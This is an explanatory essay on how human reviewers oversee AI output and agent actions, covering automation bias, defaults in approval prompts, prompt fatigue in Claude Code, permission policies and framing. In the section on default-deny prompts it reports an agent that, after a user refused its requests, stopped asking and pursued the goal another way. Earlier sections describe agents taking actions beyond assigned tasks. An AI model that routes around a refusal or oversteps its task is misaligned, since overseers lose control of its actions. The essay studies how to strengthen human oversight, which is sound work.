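*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, so that relying on it would not be a sensible way to improve accuracy.

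In the first experiment, people left 36% of questions unanswered when they had no AI, and 6% when they could ask it for advice. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In three further experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
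|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Advice on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people more careful with the AI. They asked for its advice less often and gave more correct answers when they had access to it. With a reminder beside every question, they also declined to answer more often. But people with AI still answered nearly every question, and lost money by doing so. In the experiment with reminders, they lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for people without AI.

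The AI also made people more confident. In the one experiment that measured this, average confidence without payment rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, even though accuracy fell from 28% to 10%.

The request button provided little protection because people pressed it for about five of the six questions. People declined less often when they had the advice, and the drop was similar whether they had to ask for it or saw it automatically. The two setups were tested in separate experiments, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives no reason to expect a button to preserve independent judgement.

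The main limitation is that the AI was almost always wrong. With a reliable AI, people might have good reason to stop saying "I don't know", and the experiments don't show what they would do. A review team can check this by comparing how often its own reviewers choose "unsure" or refer an item to a colleague when they see the AI's suggestion and when they don't. It could also ask reviewers whether they know the answer before showing them the AI's, though Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test that order.

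### Suggestions that are already filled in

A prefilled answer changes the reviewer's task from finding an answer to deciding whether the suggested one is good enough. Accepting it usually takes one click, while rejecting it may mean finding and typing a replacement.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of requiring annotators to correct the AI figures they reject. Its 2,784 annotators saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and said whether the figure was correct. Half of them also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's.

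People who had to enter a figure rejected fewer of the AI's suggestions, so they missed more of its errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher in the raw comparison (68% against 66%), with no clear difference after statistical adjustment. Whether the extra work is harmful therefore depends on which mistake is worse, and a missed error in a medical record may matter far more than an unnecessary correction.

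Beck and colleagues also tried to change annotators' expectations by making the AI's first three figures all correct for some and all wrong for others, but this had no clear effect on how they handled the next seven. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% had no clear effect either. Annotators who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors. Every annotator saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much the suggestions raised or lowered accuracy.

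Reviewers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. The annotators caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. A prefilled answer is less risky when it is easy to check, as when the reviewer can look up a number in the table. If checking takes as much work as solving the problem from scratch, reviewers have a strong incentive to skip it.

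In labelling tasks without a single right answer, suggestions can have an even larger effect. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers label excerpts from community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts about health and vaccination in New York and 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

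When annotators worked without suggestions, the majority chose about 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. When they saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the display. One display listed the labels as text, another also disclosed that they came from an AI, and a third highlighted them in the form in advance. Disclosing that the labels came from an AI therefore did little to reduce the overlap.

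Highlighted labels had the strongest effect on unanimity. All five annotators agreed with 38% of GPT-4's labels when the labels were highlighted, compared with 8% when the annotators had no suggestions.

The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt without them, 66 seconds with highlighted labels and 78 seconds with a list. Some of the increase may come from answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident in their work, so a manager looking at their confidence or agreement would not have noticed that the labels had changed.

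### Why assisted labels cannot test the AI

Teams often measure an AI's accuracy by comparing its labels with human ones. If the people saw the AI's labels first, some of the agreement comes from copying. Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for finding the right labels without adding wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against labels people made unassisted and 0.79 against labels people made with GPT-4's help.

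For example, suppose an AI is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, unaided reviewers are right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time. If the reviewers instead copy the AI on a random half of the questions and judge the rest themselves, agreement rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 79%.

Copying can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a second AI is right 70% of the time and its errors are unrelated to those of the first AI or the reviewers. Against the unaided labels, it would score 66% and the first AI 58%. Against the assisted labels, it would score 60% and the first AI 79%, even though the second AI is the better model.

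Using a different AI to make the suggestions may not solve the problem. In Schroeder and colleagues' data, Llama 3.1 scored 0.44 against the unassisted human labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. The two models' labels were more similar to each other than to the human majority's, so labels made with GPT-4's help could inflate Llama's score too.

The suggestions may have improved the labels, since crowd workers can overlook a label that fits and an AI may remind them of it. Measuring agreement with the same AI can't establish this, because agreement would rise whether the suggestions were helpful or misleading.

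The change can also affect conclusions about the people in the data. Without help, the annotators found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, they found 19. A health department reading the assisted labels might conclude that statistics matter much more to this community than the unassisted labels indicate.

Labels made with the AI's suggestions visible can still be useful for sorting documents or producing a first draft of a dataset. To test the AI, a team needs a random sample of items that reviewers label without seeing any suggestions. Reviewers who have seen the AI's answer to an item shouldn't label that item for this sample, because they may still remember the answer.

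### Choosing a sequence

The team can use the same unassisted sample to measure how accurate the reviewers and the AI are separately, and how often they make the same mistakes. This requires trusted answers from another source, such as a panel of experts or a later test result.

Besides the sequences in the first table, the team can keep both judgements independent throughout. In the method that Berger and colleagues studied, a person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. If people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all errors are independent, the result of a two-choice question is right with probability

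ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah.

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are right, where only the two people are right, and where the AI and the second person are right.

The next table compares this method with showing people the AI's answer after they have given their own. It assumes independent errors and uses the switching rates from Berger and colleagues, who found that people accepted opposing advice 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% when it was wrong.

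| Person alone | AI alone | Own judgement, then advice | Independent answers with a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| 60% | 90% | 71% | 79% |
| 90% | 60% | 85% | 92% |

If people and the AI are similarly accurate and make different mistakes, independent answers with a tiebreaker are the best choice in this table. Berger and colleagues found that this method beat advice by 4.45 percentage points on average in the real datasets, though they calculated this from existing decisions rather than running the method live. The method needs a second person whenever the first reviewer and the AI disagree, which happened in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A team without a second person available can have a single reviewer judge first, then give a short reason for keeping any answer that conflicts with the AI's, although none of these experiments tested requiring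 a reason.

If the AI is much more accurate, asking people to judge first can waste its advantage. Under the same assumptions, the tiebreaker method beats the AI alone only if

(h/(1 − h))² > a/(1 − a).

Reviewers who are right 75% of the time can improve on an AI's accuracy only if the AI is right no more than 90% of the time. If the AI is more accurate than that, it makes sense to show its suggestion first and have reviewers concentrate on the kinds of item where it is known to fail. Berger and colleagues found that the method did worse than some forms of advice with explanations when people had to spot fake hotel reviews, a task on which people alone were right only 51% of the time.

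If the reviewers are much more accurate than the AI, the team should let them judge first and may be better off not showing them the AI's answer at all. In the table, advice lowers their accuracy from 90% to 85%, because when the AI disagrees with them, it is wrong far more often than right. Real reviewers might learn to ignore such a poor AI. A tiebreaker helps only slightly here, so it is hard to justify except for serious decisions.

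All of these arrangements work less well when the person and the AI make the same errors, because nobody looks again at a wrong answer they agree on. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the errors will coincide in 4% of cases. If the errors coincide in 12% of cases, a tiebreaker who sees only disagreements can't raise accuracy above 88%. Overlap is common in practice. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the AI had wrongly disagreed with the first person, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

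Changing the sequence can't supply knowledge that both the reviewer and the AI lack. The emissions annotators missed most errors that involved the reporting rules, and if the AI also gets those rules wrong, the team needs someone who knows them or a separate automated check. The team should also send that person a random sample of the answers on which the reviewer and the AI agree, since those would otherwise get no further review.

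## Setting defaults and approval prompts

Like a prefilled label, an approval prompt needs a default, but this default determines what the system does if the reviewer doesn't answer. With the wrong default, the system could send a file or delete a folder while the reviewer is away. Even when the reviewer does answer, the prompt can make one answer easier to give than the other.

### Why people keep a default

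Suppose an agent proposes deleting 300 old files, and the tool has already selected "approve". Researchers usually give three reasons why people leave such a default unchanged: changing it takes effort, it seems to be a recommendation, and it becomes the reference point for judging the other options.

Changing a default takes at least a moment's thought and an extra click. If that effort is why reviewers keep the default, they should refuse more often when refusing takes a single click, and less often when they are in a hurry.

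A default can also look like advice. Reviewers may assume that the tool's makers preselected "approve" because it is usually right. In that case, making "deny" easier to select would change little, but telling reviewers that the default is arbitrary should weaken its influence. Reviewers who distrust the tool might do the opposite of what it seems to recommend. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) cites research from 2004 in which sceptical shoppers reacted against product defaults in this way.

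Finally, people can treat the default as the reference point for gains and losses. If keeping files is the default, approving their deletion means losing them, whereas if deletion is the default, refusing means giving up a tidy disk. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains, so if this account is right, the default will affect their choice even when both answers are equally easy and nobody seems to recommend either.

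All three could favour approval even when nothing in the prompt is preselected. Approving ends the interruption, while refusing often means telling the agent what to do instead. Users may take the request itself as a sign that the action is useful. If the agent is halfway through a task, refusing can also feel like throwing away progress. Approving may therefore still be the easier choice when a designer sets the default to "deny".

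### How large are default effects?

In 2019, Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants, and found an average effect of d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If half of people pick an option when it isn't the default, a d of 0.68 means roughly 77% pick it when it is.

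Effects varied widely around that average, from −0.5 to 2, and White and colleagues point out that the study features Jachimowicz and colleagues examined explained only 6.7% of the variance. In one study, 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrolment was the default, compared with 50% when it wasn't. In another, fewer parents were willing to have their sons vaccinated when vaccination was the default (52%) than when it wasn't (75%).

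Defaults had larger effects when people took them as a recommendation or used them as the reference point for judging other options. Effort made no detectable difference, but the estimate was imprecise (−0.05, with a standard error of 0.15), so the number of clicks could still have a moderate influence in either direction.

In a larger analysis, *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined more than 440 effects from over 200 publications on nudges, which change how options are arranged or presented to steer people towards one of them. The average effect size was 0.43 after a correction to the data. Defaults did better than most techniques, with an effect size of 0.62 in the original, uncorrected version. But small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests publication bias, as researchers may not have published small studies that were unsuccessful.

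Researchers disputed how much this matters. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the average effect would fall to 0.31 if publication bias were moderate and 0.08 if it were severe, but they kept 0.43 as their main result. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, put the corrected average at 0.04. A nudge with that effect would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to only about 52%.

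The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is stronger than their result for defaults, though. They estimated an effect of 0.12 for nudges that change the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 0.43, and they call the evidence for this category undecided. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the estimated effect rose to 0.23, and the data favoured an effect by about three to one.

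Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They still make an exception to their pessimism for defaults, but they support it with the 2019 average and did not correct the default studies.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero averages depend on the corrections' assumption that the true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Since 91% of the reported effects are positive, a symmetric curve centred near zero implies that many negative effects went unpublished. The same data would also fit a lopsided curve, in which most nudges do little, some do a lot and few backfire, and the published results alone can't show which curve is right.

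Replication Index also calculates that the positive effects still average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the corrected model. These averages give little reassurance about a new nudge, because the average of only the positive effects is always positive. If effects followed a bell curve centred at zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive ones would average 0.40 even though half of all nudges backfired. A designer who doesn't know whether a new nudge will help or backfire therefore can't expect an effect of 0.40.

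Complete records of trials avoid the problem of unpublished results. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, who obtained all 126 trials run by two organisations that design nudges for governments. Those nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points for trials in academic journals. Mertens and colleagues reply that only 7% of the studies in that comparison meet the criteria they use themselves, partly because government trials often combine several techniques.

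Defaults probably influence people, and the evidence for their effect is better than the evidence for nudges in general. But the published average effects come from pensions, donations and purchases, so they are a poor guide to how defaults will affect people using a review tool. A team can measure the effect directly by randomly changing which answer the tool preselects on requests where either answer is harmless.

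### Decisions made in two seconds

Time pressure seems to strengthen the effect of defaults, at least when people have very little time. White and colleagues asked people whether they would donate a 10-cent bonus to charity. For some people the default was to donate, and for others it was to keep the money. In three of the experiments, some participants had two seconds to decide and the rest had no time limit.

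| Time to decide | Donated when donating was the default | Donated when keeping the money was the default |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 78% | 33% |
| Longer or unlimited | 61% | 51% |

Across all the studies combined (2,359 decisions), the default made a difference of 45 percentage points under time pressure and 10 points without it. In the largest single experiment, with 637 Americans, the default made almost no difference when time was unlimited (66% against 64%).

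Part of the effect may be mechanical. In one experiment, the hurried participants had only 2 seconds and took 2 seconds on average, so many probably ran out of time and got the default automatically. That is more like a prompt that times out than one that waits for a busy person.

Two earlier experiments by other researchers found that decision time made no difference, but their participants took between about 20 seconds and 5 minutes to decide. The later result may therefore apply to someone who dismisses a prompt in a second or two, but not to a marker who spends 15 seconds on an exam answer.

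Defaults affected people most when they faced a deadline they didn't know about. In the largest experiment, the default made a difference of 65 points among these participants, and 46 points among those who knew about the deadline. If a request will expire, the tool should at least show how much time is left.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. When the agent presents a whole plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time.

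Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but the 97% can't establish it, because careful reviewers also approve nearly everything when nearly everything is safe. Each of these invented reviewers approves about 97% of requests:

| Share of requests that are unsafe | What the reviewer rejects | Unsafe requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Every unsafe request and nothing else | 100% |
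| 1% | Half of the unsafe requests and 2.5% of the safe ones | 50% |
| 1% | 3% of all requests, at random | 3% |

The contrast with plans is also hard to interpret. People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the proposed design or remembering something they forgot to ask for. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't carried it out yet. The 39% shows that users don't approve everything they see, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step inside a plan, and Anthropic reports no test of that.

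An experiment that tested people with a dangerous command is much more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

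Of the testers, 14% refused the dangerous command and 86% approved it. It's unclear why they approved it, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, as ordinary users do, they were over four times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, so some of them were reading the commands. If they refused 13%, they could hardly tell the dangerous command from the harmless ones.

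About 17% of testers refused the dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with habituation, in which people respond less to something they see repeatedly. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command appeared. If it didn't, testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 of them before seeing it. The lower refusal rate could also mean that tired testers stopped refusing anything, rather than that they became worse at recognising danger. Distinguishing between these explanations requires separate measures of sensitivity and threshold, like those used in testing an interface.

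The setting probably matters too, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. In the invoice experiment described at the start, volunteers who saw only a bare prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests, but half of their requests were unsafe and judging them was their only task. People who approve commands while trying to get something else done would probably catch a smaller share.

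Anthropic published these figures while announcing a feature that replaces most of the prompts, so it had a commercial reason to make manual approval look ineffective. The post gives no examples of the planted commands, so it is hard to judge how obvious they were. The rate may not carry over to other tools. But even if people caught several times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them, so a team that relies on frequent prompts to stop rare disasters has good reason to test whether those prompts work.

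### How reviewers describe their own habits

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. About a fifth (20.6%) said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

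These are people's accounts of their own behaviour, and some will have made it sound better than it was. The interviews show more clearly how attention fades. One practitioner had worried about permissions at first, but kept seeing similar requests and "stopped caring". Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

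However, 76.6% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This is sensible if the type of command shows the danger, but it offers little protection against a dangerous action that looks routine, such as sending report.csv.

Many users turn approval prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Showing prompts too often can therefore lead users to disable them and miss the rare useful warning.

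Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Someone who has clicked "allow" 40 times may trust the action, or may be tired or late for a deadline. If the tool learns from those clicks to stop asking, a brief lapse in attention permanently removes the approval step.

### Rules written in advance

If people stop reading prompts, it seems sensible to have them set rules beforehand, when they are calm and have time to think. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. The participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other 7, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

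One group approved or denied every action. A second group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. For a third group, an automated check allowed 8 of the required actions and sent the other 10 actions, including all 7 that went too far, to the participant for approval.

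| | Decided every action | Wrote rules first | Decided the 10 passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 35 | 44 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10.9 | 10 |
| Excess actions blocked | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| Excess actions approved when the tool asked | 40% | 67% | 46% |

The people who wrote rules blocked a smaller share of the excess actions than those who decided every action, with an adjusted difference of 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they usually approved the actions when asked. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133.

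Even with every automatic block counted as a refusal, 60% of excess actions went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action. A selection effect therefore doesn't fully explain the difference, even though people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't get prompts about it. Perhaps people felt they had already been careful by writing rules and relaxed afterwards. Yan didn't test this, and the experiment can't show why approvals rose.

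The size of the gap warrants caution. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, although the original randomised sample, which had only 16 rule writers, gave a similar result. The trial was also a simulation in which nobody's money or messages were at risk. Many real users would welcome some actions outside the assigned tasks, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. All 31 rule writers whom the tool asked about that call approved it. But approvals also rose, from 35% to 59%, for permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which is harder to excuse.

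Choosing "ask" can be less cautious than it looks, because it protects people only if they judge well when the prompt appears. In the private-information category, every action went beyond the assigned tasks, so "never" would have blocked them all without affecting the work. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance which requests would come up, so keeping the decision open was reasonable.

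Simply cutting the number of prompts may not help. The third group made 10 decisions instead of 18, yet blocked no more of the excess actions than people who decided everything. Eighteen prompts may be too few for fatigue to matter, so fewer prompts could still help over a working day, but this trial gives no evidence that they do.

Yan suggests that a tool could detect repeated approvals and offer a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient. But the approvals may reflect fatigue. Asking the user to confirm the rule helps, but the confirmation is another prompt, and a tired person may accept it as quickly as the rest. The tool could save these offers for the end of the day and list the past actions that each rule would have covered.

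### When silence counts as approval

Some tools let the agent carry on unless the reviewer steps in. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement with 22 people, using websites that contained manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Each participant did eight tasks alone. In another eight, they watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing the work. They could pause or skip the recording, and letting it play on counted as approval.

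In 10 of the 16 types of design, participants avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing the agent than when alone. They avoided it equally often in 4 types and less often in 2. With preselected options, the avoidance rate was 33% when participants were alone and 80% when they were overseeing the agent. Each rate comes from about 11 people, so the individual figures are very rough.

This result is partly due to the agent, so it supports a default of approval less than it might seem to. Tang and colleagues chose Operator because it had done best in their earlier tests, and it paused to ask before sensitive steps. Participants almost always examined the action when it paused. Otherwise they tended to accept what it was doing unless something looked odd, such as the agent agreeing to terms and conditions without scrolling through them. When something did look odd, many ended the task,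 which avoided the manipulation even if they hadn't recognised it.

Overseeing the agent also narrowed what people saw. Participants said they noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when overseeing and 59% when working alone. One said that the agent had picked a product and "I did not even see other ones." The recorded approval doesn't show whether a person checked the choice or missed it. If a tool treats silence as consent, its records can show an auditor only that nobody objected.

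The participants were watching a short video for an hour-long paid study, but at work, a person who lets an agent run is likely to be reading email. If so, their failure to object is not evidence about whether the action was acceptable.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What happens | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Default deny | The agent waits, or drops the action, if nobody answers | Work stalls, so people approve quickly or switch the prompts off |
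| Default approve | The action goes ahead unless somebody stops it | Inattention becomes consent |
| Forced choice | The reviewer must actively pick "approve" or "deny" | The same click every time, without reading |
| "Unsure, escalate" | The action waits while somebody else decides | Nobody uses it, or one expert gets every hard case |
| Fewer, larger approvals | The reviewer approves a plan or a group of actions | A dangerous step hides among ordinary ones |

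For an unanswered request, the choice between denial and approval depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that the action is unsafe, H the harm if an unsafe action goes ahead, and D the cost of holding up a safe one. Approving by default costs less on average when

pH < (1 − p)D, which is the same as p < D/(D + H).

Suppose that delaying a correct action wastes 30 minutes of work. If the agent is about to overwrite a draft that takes 5 minutes to restore, approving by default wastes less time on average unless the chance of a mistake exceeds 86%. If it is about to delete a database that would take 10,000 minutes to rebuild, denying by default wastes less time once that chance exceeds 0.3%. A single default for every action will therefore be wrong for many of them. For actions that are easy to undo, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an option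 to reverse the action afterwards.

Denying requests by default protects only against requests that go unanswered. It doesn't prevent hurried approvals, and it may encourage them because the agent has to wait for an answer. It also doesn't settle whether a refusal covers only the requested action or other ways of achieving the same result. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A prompt could offer "not this command" and "not this approach" as separate answers. If the agent asked to read a password file, the second answer would also rule out other ways of obtaining the password.

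Forced choice removes the preselected answer. In an online experiment by Johnson and Goldstein that White and colleagues describe, 82% of people agreed to be organ donors when donation was the default, 42% when it wasn't, and 79% when they had to choose actively. So active choice can keep people from ending up with a default that many of them don't want. But those participants answered one unfamiliar question, whereas by the fiftieth prompt of the day people may have formed a habit of pressing "approve", and having to press something doesn't interrupt it. Swapping the buttons at random would disrupt the habitual movement but also cause slips, including accidental approvals.

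**Escalation.** An "unsure" button lets a reviewer ask for a second opinion instead of guessing. This is worthwhile when the second opinion takes less time than either mistake would waste. If a colleague needs 10 minutes and always gets the answer right, escalating the database deletion saves time on average when the chance that it is unsafe is between 0.1% and 67%. Escalating the draft never saves time, because even a certain mistake would waste only 5 minutes.

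An "unsure" button helps only if people press it. In the experiments on film questions, people almost never declined to answer once they had an AI's advice, and an agent's request for approval may similarly make reviewers less likely to say they are unsure. Pressing "unsure" should therefore take no more effort than pressing "approve", and managers shouldn't count escalations against the reviewer. The action must stay paused while an escalation is pending.

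Too many escalations shift the fatigue to the expert who receives them. If 100 people each handle 100 prompts a day and escalate 2% of them to one expert, that expert receives 200 cases a day. The expert needs enough time and information to investigate, and the authority to refuse. A case is escalated only if it goes to someone else, whereas the "ask" rules in Yan's trial sent it back to the same person later.

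Asking the reviewer to approve a whole plan at once reduces interruptions and lets them judge whether the agent has understood the task. But the reviewer can approve only what is in the plan. In the invoice example, they would have no reason to reject "prepare a report and send it to the auditor", because the raw rows enter the file later. If approval waits until the end, an early mistake may already have spoiled all the work after it. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the finished result, though this preference doesn't show that they caught more errors.

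The most promising arrangement for coding agents and office assistants is probably to have the reviewer approve a plan at the start, let the agent carry out the reversible steps in it, and ask the reviewer again before anything irreversible or outside the plan. Those later prompts should wait for an answer and let the reviewer escalate the decision. None of these studies tested this combination, so a team that adopts it should plant harmless imitations of dangerous steps, both in plans and in single prompts, and record how often reviewers catch them and how often they refuse ordinary requests.

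## Wording and organising the material under review

The default determines what happens when nobody reads the prompt, but the decision of a reviewer who reads it also depends on how the tool describes the action. "Framing" can refer to three different changes to that description, which need different remedies.

Suppose a coding agent has changed a program, and the new version passes 95 of 100 tests. The tool can reword this as "fails 5 of 100 tests". It can rearrange the report by moving the failed tests from the end to the top. Or it can select different facts, for example by leaving out that one of the failed tests checks passwords.

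Rewording or rearranging material leaves a careful reader with the same information, so if the verdict changes, the cause is how people read. But selecting what to include changes what a reader can know. A reviewer who rejects the program after learning about the password test is responding sensibly to a new fact, not showing bias. A designer can check for selection by asking whether a reader with unlimited time could work out each version from the other, because if not, the versions contain different facts.

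### The same fact in different words

In the classic medical example, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients would survive, and others read how many would die.

| Of 100 patients | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
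|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Among those who read about survival, 75% chose surgery, compared with 58% of those who read about deaths. Doctors shifted in the same direction as everyone else. McNeil and colleagues attributed the shift to the difference between 0 and 10 deaths feeling larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors.

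Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, offer a simpler explanation. They repeated the experiment with 150 students and found a much larger gap, with 81% choosing surgery under the survival wording and 20% under the mortality wording. Many students given the mortality wording had wrongly added the figures together. The figures are cumulative, so the 32 deaths after one year include the 10 during treatment. Adding 10, 32 and 66 counts some deaths more than once and gives 108 deaths among 100 patients.

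In a second experiment, some students read that 10 patients would die during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. The gap between the survival and mortality wordings almost disappeared for these students (73% against 71%), but remained large for those given the original wording (64% against 22%). Each group had only about 45 students, so a gap as large as the original 17 points could remain even with the clearer wording. Still, misreading seems to explain much of the effect. A review tool that reports "3 errors by step 1, 7 by step 2 and 12 by step 3" is open to the same misreading.

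*Doctors and Patients’ Susceptibility to Framing Bias* describes a larger but not identical test. In a postal survey, 1,431 doctors and 1,121 patients read about an invented drug trial and said whether the new drug was more effective than the old one.

| Description of the result | Doctors who rated the new drug more effective | Patients who did |
|---|---|---|
| 96% survive with the new drug, 94% with the old | 51.8% | 51.7% |
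| 4% die with the new drug, 6% with the old | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| The new drug reduces deaths by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three descriptions together | 69.8% | 71.2% |

Describing outcomes in terms of mortality instead of survival changes only the wording, but it shifted doctors' responses by 16.5 points. The phrase "reduces deaths by a third" goes beyond rewording because it leaves out the original death rate. It would be equally true if deaths fell from 60% to 40%, so readers couldn't work out how many people the drug would save. A tool that reports only that a new model "makes a third fewer errors" likewise leaves out the original error rate.

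Wording can change people's choices even when they read it correctly. In a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. *The Online Laboratory* (2010) recounts that 72% chose the certain programme when the text described the outcomes as lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when it described the same outcomes as deaths.

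This result has held up well. It replicated in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, in which Klein and colleagues repeated 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which surveyed more than 2,000 people, found that the average answer moved from 2.85 to 3.84 on a six-point scale, where higher numbers favour the gamble. *Exactly*, a 2013 post by Joe and Leif on the blog Data Colada, found that the effect survives more precise wording. One attempt to replicate it during the COVID pandemic failed, and Gaines takes this as a sign that the conditions for the effect are still unclear.

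But wording can change a choice without making it worse. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out that both programmes save 200 people on average, so the experiment can't show how much anyone lost by switching. When a reviewer approves or refuses an agent's action, one choice is usually better than the other. A team would need cases with known right answers to find out whether wording harms reviewers' work. In the meantime, teams can easily write "95 tests passed, 5 failed", which gives both counts and therefore the total.

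### The same facts in a different arrangement

Hossain and colleagues' experiment on approving agents' actions covers both selection and arrangement. The opening section compared three of its four screens. Across all four, 80 people made 960 decisions on requests involving email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. Half of the decisions were on unsafe requests.

| Screen | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
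|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57% | 16 s |
| Exact action | The description and the action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 68% | 23 s |
| Chronological log | The exact details, the user's instruction and every event in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 77% | 39 s |
| Consequence screen | The same facts as the log, organised around the action's result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 82% | 33 s |

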